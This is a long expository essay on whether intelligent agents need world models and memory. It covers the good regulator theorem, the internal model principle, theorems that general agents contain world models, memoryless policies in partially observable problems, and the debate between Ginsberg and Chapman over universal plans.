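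Both men have since set up organisations to pursue these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a general system that learns from its own experience without starting from human data. That system is still a plan, and the published evidence for the approach comes from Silver's earlier work, including AlphaZero and a 2025 paper in *Nature*. In that paper, he and DeepMind colleagues had a program discover its own reinforcement learning rule, which then outperformed rules designed by people on a standard set of Atari games.

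Sutton started Oak Lab in 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student. Its name recalls OaK, short for "options and knowledge", a design for an intelligent agent that Sutton presented in talks in 2025. The agent would pick out features of its experience, set itself the task of bringing each one about, and learn a way of behaving, called an option, that does so. It would then learn a model of what each option leads to and use those models to plan. In the corridor, walking to the end could be one option, and the agent would predict its result in a single step instead of square by square.

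Parts of OaK exist in published work. Sutton and colleagues have shown in small test problems how an agent can form such tasks and plan with the resulting options. They have also documented the main obstacle: neural networks tend to lose the ability to learn during long training. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks and found that standard methods gradually got worse until they did no better than a simple linear model. Resetting a few little-used units at a time kept the networks able to learn. OaK needs networks that can keep learning reliably for a lifetime, and Sutton has said this part of the design is still missing.

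## The view that general agents must contain a world model

Silver and Sutton want to give their agent a world model because they expect it to help. A stronger claim is that any sufficiently general agent already contains one, even if its designers didn't plan it. If so, no generally intelligent system can be "reactive" in the sense of lacking a world model. The claim doesn't depend on the other two senses of "reactive", since the agents it covers may have memory and most receive explicit goals.

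### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early version is a theorem from a 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator observes the state of a system and acts, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure predictability by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

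Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in a given state. If a regulator sometimes produces a common outcome in some state and sometimes a rarer one, always producing the common one would make outcomes more predictable overall, so the regulator can't be among the best. If it alternates between two actions that have the same outcome, a simpler regulator could do equally well with just one of them. They interpret the resulting map from states to actions as a model of the system.

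Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this map may assign the same action to every state. If closing the shutters keeps a storeroom at 12 degrees in any weather, the best regulator closes them every day. It satisfies the theorem, although its behaviour contains no information about the weather.

The theorem is also a poor fit for the devices it seems to describe. A room that stays at 40 degrees has the same entropy as one that stays at 20, so the theorem's standard of success doesn't depend on the set point. And its regulator responds to the state that causes the outcome, whereas a thermostat measures the outcome, the room's temperature, and repeatedly corrects it.

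### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more informative result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. It implies that a controller must contain an integrator, such as the running total in the PI thermostat, to cancel a constant disturbance completely and keep doing so when the room's properties change a little.

For example, to hold the room at 20 degrees, the thermostat's heater has to supply 2 degrees of heating per hour when it is 0 outside and 3 when it is −10. The error is zero in both cases, so a controller whose output depends only on the current error would give the same output in both, and could hold the room at exactly 20 for at most one outside temperature. To manage both, the controller needs an internal quantity that can stay at any value while the error is zero and changes whenever it isn't, such as an integrator's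 running total of the error.

A controller with an outdoor thermometer could do without one by setting the heating to 0.1 × (20 − T_out). But if someone opens a window and the heat loss doubles, the room falls to 10 degrees when it is 0 outside. The principle excludes this controller because it requires controllers to tolerate such changes.

In general, the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. An integrator can do this for a constant disturbance because its output stays constant when it has no input. If the outside temperature swings 5 degrees either side of its average each day, the PI thermostat with the earlier gains lets the room swing by about 1 degree. To remove that swing completely, the controller would need an internal oscillator with a period of 24 hours.

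So some successful feedback controllers must contain a model, but that model only describes how the disturbance changes over time, not what an action will do. The PI thermostat has an integrator and still keeps making the room colder if its heater starts cooling the room instead of warming it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also observes that such results concern specialised regulation tasks, and so they don't settle what a more general agent needs.

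### Agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a result about general agents and predictive models. Their environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can see which state it is in. A world model here is an approximation of all these transition probabilities.

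The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that can also use the whole history. The simplest goals are to do or reach something now, at the next step, or eventually. These combine into sequences, and a goal may let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by repairing a machine, which takes a series of actions that must each have the right result, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

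Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, but not that it is rational or has any particular design. They measure competence by a failure rate δ. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve each goal up to depth n at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible policy would. If that policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

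Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that for n greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of this probability with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the bound for a few cases.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
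|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 201 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2001 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.010 |

Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the error. An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible must still contain an accurate model if it can do that well on deep enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. In the last row, the error can be as large as the probability itself, so the agent's policy need not distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred times from one that never happens.

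### How one action reveals a probability

The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent goals that force it to choose between two options. Suppose a robot stands at a door that sticks and opens with probability 0.7 when pushed. An investigator who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or step right and then have it open more than k times in ten pushes. The first step commits the robot to one of the two.

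The chances of success are:

| k | Step left: at most k openings | Step right: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The investigator repeats the question with different values of k and notes where the first step changes. The best policy steps right for k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. A change at 7 means the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, and Richens and colleagues would estimate it as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With a hundred pushes, the change comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The robot never has to push the door, because the investigator only needs to know what its first step would be. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

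The point of change is less certain with a less competent agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may take the worse option only when it is at least 90 per cent as good as the better one. No row in the table has options that close, so the change still comes at k = 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, either option is acceptable at k = 6 and k = 7, so the change may come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate may be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

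The robot has to come back to the door each time, but the proof sets no deadline for doing so. Because the robot can always get back eventually, the best chance of achieving each option depends only on how often the door opens, not on the robot's skill at getting around. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push counts as two sub-goals (reaching the door and getting the result) and the first step counts as one more.

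The theorem also assumes more than it needs, because the agent only has to be good at a small family of either-or goals for each transition, not at every goal of depth n.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

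For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, with no improvement beyond that. For agents with only 500 steps, the error was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. Presumably the remaining error was in what the agents had learned, so deeper goals couldn't remove it.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's condition for any useful failure rate. The procedure worked anyway, because the agents did well on average. This suggests the strict condition isn't essential in practice, at least in a small environment.

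However, each of these agents learned an explicit model from exploring and used it to choose its actions. The extraction procedure used only those choices, so the test shows that it can recover a model from behaviour that a model produced, but not that agents trained without a model develop one.

### Agents that pursue only immediate results

The same paper proves a contrasting theorem about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their next action. Even if such an agent always makes the best possible choice for any target, its policy does not narrow the possible range of any transition probability, which could still lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

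A myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to hit the target. Consider a machine with two buttons, and an agent that presses the left one whenever it wants a drink. This is the best choice if the left button works 90 per cent of the time and the right one 80 per cent, but it is also a best choice if both work 90 per cent of the time, or if both work 1 per cent of the time. In general, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. The agent's behaviour therefore shows that the left button is at least as good as the right, but not how likely either button is to work.

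This theorem allows reactive systems to do much of what they do well without a world model. A thermostat whose only task is to bring the room closer to 20 degrees over the next minute needs to rely only on the fact that heating warms the room. Even if it keeps the room comfortable for years by making one such correction after another, neither theorem gives any reason to expect a world model in it, because its task never requires it to commit in advance to a sequence of results. Nayebi connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task takes several coordinated steps.

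A myopic agent could still contain a world model. The theorem shows that perfect performance at immediate goals is no evidence of one.

Neither result covers a robot whose single goal is to reach the kitchen eventually. The robot isn't myopic, but its goal has a depth of 1, and the first theorem provides no useful bound at that depth. Since there is no deadline, the robot can wander at random until it arrives. In practice people want robots to arrive soon, which takes some knowledge of the building, but neither theorem measures how much.

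### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and that it can see the full state of its environment. Real agents often satisfy neither condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that chooses between the two options at the door by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices contain no information about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. With that condition, the theorem still holds for agents that randomise, but with a looser bound. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

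Surprisingly, partial observability makes no further difference to the bound. Even if every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is, the theorem still implies that a competent agent's policy contains the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the either-or goals don't require intelligent movement. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary, perhaps without recognising that it has done so. The agent needs knowledge only for the first step, when it commits itself to few openings or many.

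This works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, which someone other than the agent has to check. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent for which every state looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough. The theorem is therefore less reassuring about partial observability than its title suggests.

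Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original options cover many possible sequences, because a door can open 7 times out of 10 in many orders. In the simpler version, each option is a single sequence. For example, the agent chooses between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. If a push works with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24. The best policy therefore chooses the failures when three are required and the opening when four are required. From these two choices alone, one can infer that the probability of a push working is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

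Nayebi replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with one of low average regret, where regret is the fraction of the best possible success that the agent loses. He treats each goal as a bet between two options. If their chances of success are 90 and 10 per cent, an agent that takes the worse option a tenth of the time loses about 9 per cent of the best possible success. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, choosing by coin toss loses only 2 per cent. An agent with low average regret must therefore get the clear cases right, but may do no better than chance on the close ones.

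When the environment is partly hidden, the same argument shows that a competent agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90 per cent chance after the first history and a 10 per cent chance after the second. An agent that can't tell the histories apart has to bet the same way after both. If they are equally common, its average success rate will be about 44 per cent below the best possible, however it bets. To do better, it must remember something that distinguishes them. This doesn't require the agent to remember everything. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

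### One reward instead of many goals

Many agents have only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. The reward can be any non-constant function of the state. The policy is deterministic and memoryless, so it is a list that gives one action for each state. They assume that before seeing the policy, an observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely.

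Learning which list of actions is best, with one action for each state, gives information about the environment equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible lists. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state produces a different environment, whose best list has those actions swapped in that state. By this symmetry, each list is best in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which list is best rules out all but about one in 95 trillion of them.

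A simple list of reflexes can therefore contain information about the world it suits. This list takes exactly 46 bits to write down, and all 46 are information about that world. But a world model needs far more. Describing this environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, and 46 bits leave nearly all of them undetermined. An agent with one goal needs to know only which action is best in each state, while an agent with many goals also needs to know what the other actions do.

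Harwood and colleagues show that the result holds even if only the next reward counts, provided that the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with the theorem about myopic agents, though the two seem to conflict, because they measure different things. The 46 bits describe how the actions rank in each state, and a ranking can exclude a vast number of environments without limiting the value of any one probability.

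### Changed environments and causes

In all of these results, the environment stays the same. An earlier paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), considers an agent whose task stays the same while its environment changes. Richens and colleagues summarise its result as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what influences what.

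Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a room has a lamp and an indicator light that always switch on and off together. The lamp's current may drive the indicator, or the indicator's circuit may drive the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent that knows them can achieve any goal involving the two lights without knowing which one controls the other. But if somebody cuts the wire to the indicator, the agent needs to know which light controls the other to predict whether the lamp will still work.

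The mouse on ice counted as an agent because it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A system that passes this test for one change might need only a simple rule, such as reversing direction whenever it ends up on the wrong side. According to the 2024 result, a system that passes it for enough different changes must contain a causal model, even if it is made up entirely of such rules.

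Nayebi identifies a further limit of these methods. The model extracted from an agent can be used to predict what would happen if the agent took a certain action, but it doesn't generally show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent can try either of two doors, and each opens half the time. The same hidden event might open both doors together, or each might open independently. If the agent has just failed to open the left door, the right one would also have stayed shut in the first case, but would have had an even chance of opening in the second. The probabilities for each action are the same in both cases.

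### How much competence the theorem assumes

The main published criticism is that no realistic agent is competent in the way the 2025 theorem requires. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that are deterministic and, for each goal, memoryless. It proves that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the agent does worse than that rate allows.

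Small flaws can compound. If an agent's choice at one junction works 90 per cent as well as the best choice, and a goal requires it to pass that junction successfully 50 times, its chance of achieving the goal is about half a per cent of the best possible. This undermines the idea that making the goals deeper is enough to extract an arbitrarily accurate model from an imperfect agent, though it doesn't refute the theorem at a given depth. Nayebi's results and the 20-state test are more robust to this problem because they rely on average performance.

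Lu and colleagues also argue that a single failure rate for the whole environment hides important differences between transitions. A program that shops on the web depends heavily on a few steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, but may have a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. They propose judging the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For an even-chance transition on which the agent's failure rate is 0.1, their bound on the error is about 0.043 at n = 51, less than half the original bound. It levels off near 0.03 however deep the goals become. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's answer against it, so an investigator could use it only on transitions that are already well understood.

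Another difficulty is that the goals in the proof closely resemble questions about probabilities. Few people would ask a robot to open a door at most 70 times out of 100, and Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural. An agent that could do well at such goals without containing the probabilities would be very strange, so assuming that an agent does well at them comes close to assuming that it contains the probabilities. Richens and colleagues suggested in the original paper that many other sets of simple tasks would probably work just as well, and Cifuentes's shorter sequences support this. A proof based on the jobs people actually give robots would still be more convincing.

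The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent from its first action. An agent that needs weeks of trial and error to learn a new goal doesn't meet this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model-free learner that could learn to do almost anything, given time to practise each task. Such a learner would be general in a weaker sense than a person who can carry out an unfamiliar request straight away.

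### Containing a model and using one

The 2025 theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the environment. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

An extreme case is an agent that chooses its actions by looking them up in an enormous table, which lists an action for every combination of history and goal. The agent compares no options and predicts nothing, but if the table's entries are good enough, the theorem applies and an investigator could extract a world model by querying the agent about doors. Such an agent is reactive in that it doesn't look ahead, but it has a world model if that means information that can be used to predict the effects of actions. It also uses an explicit goal and a memory of its history.

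A planner could produce such a table by calculating every entry in advance and then deleting its model, like the program that saves the best tic-tac-toe moves. The deletion destroys nearly all of the model if the table covers only one goal, but anyone could reconstruct the model from a table that covers enough goals.

The table would be too large to build for any but very small environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 2 × 10²¹ possible histories of ten steps, and each would need an entry for every goal. A real agent with limited storage has to compress this information, and one compact way to produce good actions for many goals is to store a model and calculate from it. This efficiency argument makes it plausible that general agents plan, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. A trained network might instead store many partial shortcuts that together contain the probabilities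 without representing them in any one place.

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. The theorem has little bearing on the robots he built. Allen and Herbert each had a fixed set of jobs and couldn't accept a new goal, let alone a sequence of fifty sub-goals. But it does count against his expectation that the same approach would extend to all of human intelligence, since people can take on new multi-step goals and often succeed on the first attempt.

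The theorem also bears on the choice between model-free and model-based learning. It applies to the trained policy, so a general enough policy contains a model even if it was produced by a model-free method and nobody trained it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues conclude that this removes a main reason for choosing model-free methods, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. Training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning how its environment works, and where that can't be learned, no agent can be reliably competent at long tasks. A designer might still prefer a model-free method if it proved to be an easier way to give the agent the same information.

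## What a machine without memory cannot do

The theorems about world models cover agents that can remember. In its strictest sense, "reactive" describes an agent whose action depends only on what it senses at that moment. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, use "reactive" and "memoryless" for the same kind of policy. This definition restricts only memory, so a memoryless agent can still have an explicit goal many steps away, unlike the myopic agents of the previous section. It can even plan, as a model predictive controller does when its sensors show the full state of the system. Few real systems are memoryless. The PI thermostat keeps a running total, and even swimming bacteria compare the present with the recent past.

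### A corridor with two look-alike cells

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, with the goal in the middle cell. It starts at either end with equal probability and moves one cell left or right at each step. The left end has a red wall and the right end has a green one, so the robot can tell the ends apart. The two cells beside the goal look identical.

At each end the robot can move only one way, so memoryless rules can differ only in what they do in the look-alike cells. If the rule is "go right", the robot gets from the left end to the goal in two steps. From the right end it moves left into a look-alike cell, then right to where it started, and repeats this forever. "Go left" fails in the same way from the left end.

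The robot does better by tossing a coin in the look-alike cells. Let E be the average number of steps from an end. After two steps the robot is at the goal half the time and back at the same end the other half, so

E = 2 + E/2

which gives E = 4. No memoryless rule has a lower average here. A robot that goes right with probability p needs 2/p steps on average from the left end and 2/(1 − p) from the right, and the mean of the two is lowest when p is one half.

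If the robot uses one bit of memory to record which end it came from, it always arrives in two steps. A clock also helps, but less. With only a clock, the robot can go right on its second step and left on its fourth, which takes two steps from the left end and four from the right, an average of three.

Memory matters more in a longer corridor. If the goal is ten cells from each end and all the cells in between look alike, a robot that tosses a coin takes 100 steps on average, while one that remembers takes 10. In general, the coin-tossing robot's average number of steps is the square of the distance.

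Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, give a similar example in a maze of 13 cells, where the agent senses only its immediate surroundings. Two of the cells look the same, and any rule that always takes the same action in them sends the agent round in circles. The best memoryless policy chooses at random between east and west there.

### When the present is enough

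The corridor would be easy if each cell had a number on the wall. The robot's problem would then be a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full state and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Every finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that is memoryless and never randomises, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, recall for agents that run indefinitely. Two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, so the best action after one is also the best after the other. (If there is a deadline, the time left has to count as part of the state.)

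When the agent sees only part of the state, researchers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Singh and colleagues show how badly a memoryless policy can do in a POMDP with an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons and no display. Pressing a different button from last time wins a pound, and pressing the same one again loses a pound. Over 100 presses, an agent that always presses the same button loses at least 98 pounds, and one that presses at random breaks even on average. An agent that remembers its last press can alternate and win at least 98 pounds.

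Larger rewards and penalties can make these differences as large as one likes, which is why a memoryless policy can be "arbitrarily" worse. Whatever their size, the fixed rule does as badly as any agent could from the second press onwards. Singh and colleagues conclude that a method designed for fully visible problems may get much worse when even a little is hidden.

Hidden states can also distort learning. Suppose two doors lead to rooms that look the same, but one room always brings a reward of 2 and the other brings nothing. The simplest temporal-difference method, which moves the value of each state towards the value of the next, stores a single value for both rooms, so it also gives both doors the same value, although one is better. Singh and colleagues note that versions of the method can tell the doors apart if they also use rewards from several steps ahead. According to *Learning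 Policies with External Memory*, one such method often performs very well, and memoryless policies do fairly well in many partly hidden environments.

Randomising is risky if a wrong choice does serious harm. In another example from Montúfar and colleagues, two states look alike, and the action that earns a high reward in one brings a heavy penalty in the other. A third action brings a moderate penalty in both and leads to a place where every action is rewarded. The third action may be the best choice for a memoryless agent, though an agent that could tell the two states apart would never choose it.

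A machine without memory can also use randomness in place of a clock. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that senses nothing and can only wait or commit itself. Such an agent might stand in the dark at a raised drawbridge that has an even chance of coming down in each minute. If the agent steps out too early, it falls. An agent that can count could wait six minutes and then cross, with a 98 per cent chance of success. A memoryless agent can't count, but it can step out with a probability of 1 per cent in each minute. It also succeeds about 98 per cent of the time, because the bridge nearly always comes down first, but it takes about 100 minutes on average.

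### Finding the best memoryless rule

A machine needs almost no computing power to follow a memoryless rule, but finding the best rule can be very hard. Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem, and six of their terms matter here:

- An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if a computer can also check its own solutions quickly.
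- PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of storage, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve in exponentially growing time.
- An ETR-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.
- For an undecidable problem, no program can give the right answer in every case.

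The first row of the table below comes from Müller and Montúfar, and the others from Asadi and colleagues.

| Problem | Any policy | Memoryless policy, or one with a fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest expected reward over a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the agent can reach a target with certainty | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Decide whether it can get as close to certainty as one likes | Undecidable | NP-complete |
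| Decide whether it can succeed with at least a given probability | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

The drawbridge example shows why the second and third rows differ. By waiting longer, the agent can get as close as it likes to certainty that the bridge is down, but the bridge might still be up however long it waits.

Ruling out or limiting memory makes each problem easier, but still difficult. In a fully visible problem, a designer can improve the action in one state without making any other improvement wrong. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) say in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that such problems can be solved efficiently in theory, though large ones remain slow to solve in practice. When states look alike, a single choice applies to all of them. That choice also affects how often the agent will be in each state, which can change what is best elsewhere.

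These results describe the worst case, and recent work suggests that good memoryless rules are often easy to find. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) presents a method that starts from any rule and improves the actions for one time step while holding the rest fixed. It then moves to the neighbouring time step, sweeping forwards and backwards through the task. The expected reward never falls, and the method stops when changing the actions at any single time step would not increase it. A rule that differs at several time steps might still do better.

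A random problem with 20 states, 4 observations, 2 actions and 6 steps has about 16.8 million possible rules. The method found the best one after 11 improvements, which a search through all of them confirmed. On a problem with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, the method took 0.7 seconds to reach a solution that a standard gradient method needed 516 seconds to find. Nobody could check whether that solution was the best, because even a smaller problem in the same paper has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rules, too many to search.

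These rules can use different actions at different time steps, so they are memoryless only if the clock doesn't count as memory. The experiments don't measure how much the machine would gain from a memory, but Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a result that does. A 2023 method by Cohen and Parmentier found memoryless policies within 20 per cent of the best possible value for 60 per cent of a large set of test problems. A machine without memory can therefore often do well, but a designer has to know whether the task contains something like the look-alike cells.

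### Memory as part of the state

The corridor robot needs only one bit, which we can think of as a note that reads "left" or "right". This is its complete rule:

| What it sees | Its note | Move | New note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Either | Right | "left" |
| Look-alike cell | "left" | Right | "left" |
| Look-alike cell | "right" | Left | "right" |
| Right end | Either | Left | "right" |

The table itself has no memory. It maps the current observation and note to a move and a new note. If we treat the note as part of the environment, the corridor has ten states instead of five, one for each combination of cell and note. The robot then has a memoryless policy that reaches the goal in two steps from either end.

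*My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 2013) states the general rule that a policy with k memory states is the same as a memoryless policy in a larger environment, whose states are all the pairs of an original state and a memory state. Results for memoryless policies therefore also apply to policies with a fixed amount of memory. The search still takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible rules grows quickly as memory is added. The corridor has 8 fixed rules without memory and 4,096 with one bit.

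Lusena and colleagues ran three search methods on ten standard problems, mostly with one to four memory states. Rules with memory often did much better than the best memoryless rule. They were more surprised that the methods were also more likely to reach the best possible result when they had more memory than the best rule needed. This is probably because extra memory allows many versions of the same good rule, so a search is more likely to find one.

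Whether a system is reactive in this strict sense therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. The robot together with its note has a memory, but the mechanism that looks up the row does not. The same is true of the PI thermostat and its running total. It is also true of a computer playing chess, because each step of the processor depends only on what the computer's memory and inputs contain at that moment. So even if each part of a brain or a computer responds only to present conditions, it doesn't follow that the whole merely reacts.

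### Marks in the environment

A robot can keep the note in the position of its hand instead of in internal memory. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, used the position of its fingers to tell whether it was on the way out or the way back. The corridor robot could do the same by opening its hand at the left end and closing it at the right. In a look-alike cell, it would then go right if its hand was open and left if it was closed.

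The robot could also leave marks in the corridor. Suppose it chalks each look-alike cell on its first visit and goes right, but goes left if the cell already has a mark. From the left end, it reaches the goal in two steps. From the right end, it takes four, because it marks the cell beside the goal, returns to the end, comes back to the marked cell and then turns left. But if the mark from an earlier trip from the left hasn't been wiped off, the robot will fail the next time it starts from the left end. It will turn left whenever it finds the old mark, return to the end and never reach the goal.

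Some organisms use marks like this. Chris Reid and colleagues reported in 2012 that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no nervous system, tends to avoid places where it has already left slime. This helped it escape a U-shaped trap with food on the far side. When the experimenters covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, so its own trail no longer stood out, it reached the food much less often.

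The slime mould's trail serves as a memory, even if the slime mould has none inside it. An experimenter testing whether an animal or a robot lacks memory must therefore clear away the marks it leaves as well as examine what is inside it.

### The size of the table

Even when its senses reveal everything relevant, a memoryless machine needs a response ready for every situation. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed preparing these responses in advance. An ordinary plan is a sequence of actions, and it fails if something unexpected happens partway through. Schoppers had a planner produce a "universal plan", which prescribes a reaction to each situation that might occur, including sabotage. While the robot runs, the environment determines which part of the plan it uses. The robot itself has no memory and doesn't look ahead, but the planner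 did look ahead when it produced the plan.

Two years later, Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that most universal plans would be far too big to store. He defined such a plan as one that gives an action for every possible situation. The machine must be able to carry out the action immediately, so the action cannot be "think about what to do". A machine with n independent yes-or-no sensors has 2ⁿ possible situations, or about a billion for 30 sensors.

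He then counts circuits. Even if the machine only has to decide whether to act, each of the 2ⁿ situations can have either answer, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. With g logic gates, one can build at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) different circuits. To have a circuit for every plan, g must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. By this formula, a typical plan for 30 sensors needs about 20 million gates, which would fit on a modern chip, but one for 60 sensors needs about ten million billion.

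Memory makes this problem worse by increasing the number of possible situations. If the machine's action can depend on the last ten readings of its 30 yes-or-no sensors, it has 300 inputs and 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

One of Ginsberg's examples is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". A universal plan needs an action for each of the more than 360,000 arrangements. Another example uses a scene from Schoppers's argument for universal plans, in which a baby wanders about moving the blocks. Ginsberg imagines putting down the first block, fetching the second, and finding that the baby has moved the first. After this happens twice, a person would try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The right choice may depend on details like whose baby it is, so a short rule about blocks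 won't produce it.

Ginsberg accepts that a machine can prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and that incomplete universal plans suit tasks such as walking or playing a video game. He also notices that his argument could apply to planning programs, because a computer running one is a collection of gates too. He thinks planning can work anyway because people manage to figure out what to do and the world is fairly predictable.

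Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, uses that concession to argue against Ginsberg. Chapman and Philip Agre had written Pengi, a program that plays a video game whose hero is a penguin, and Ginsberg had classed it as an incomplete universal plan. Chapman replies that the counting argument applies only to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning, he argues, would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, and a designer can use it to make the circuit much smaller.

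To prove the point, Chapman wrote Blockhead in a day. It solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem, in which it has to copy any stack of blocks. He ran it with 45 blocks, and it acts correctly in all of their roughly 10⁵⁶ arrangements with a central circuit of only 152 gates.

Blockhead moves a few markers around an image of the scene. It places one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and reads the letter there. It then finds another block with the same letter and places a second marker on it. A third marker moves from that block to the top of the pile above it, and Blockhead moves the pile to the table one block at a time. It puts the freed block in place, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats until that marker reaches empty space. The circuit is small because most differences between arrangements of blocks don't matter. For example, Blockhead doesn't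 have to identify the blocks in the pile it clears away.

Blockhead shows that a small circuit without a world model can deal with a huge number of situations. But it has some memory, because the positions of its markers record how far it has got, so the same scene can lead to different actions. Chapman gives this as his second reason why the counting argument doesn't apply, and says that calling Pengi reactive is a mistake. He also did some of Blockhead's work for it by devising the procedure and giving the visual system direct access to the data about the blocks. And Blockhead can't deal with the baby, since it can't decide to shut a door. Chapman admits that Pengi handles only one domain and doesn't recognise some kinds of new situation, and that many tasks require planning.

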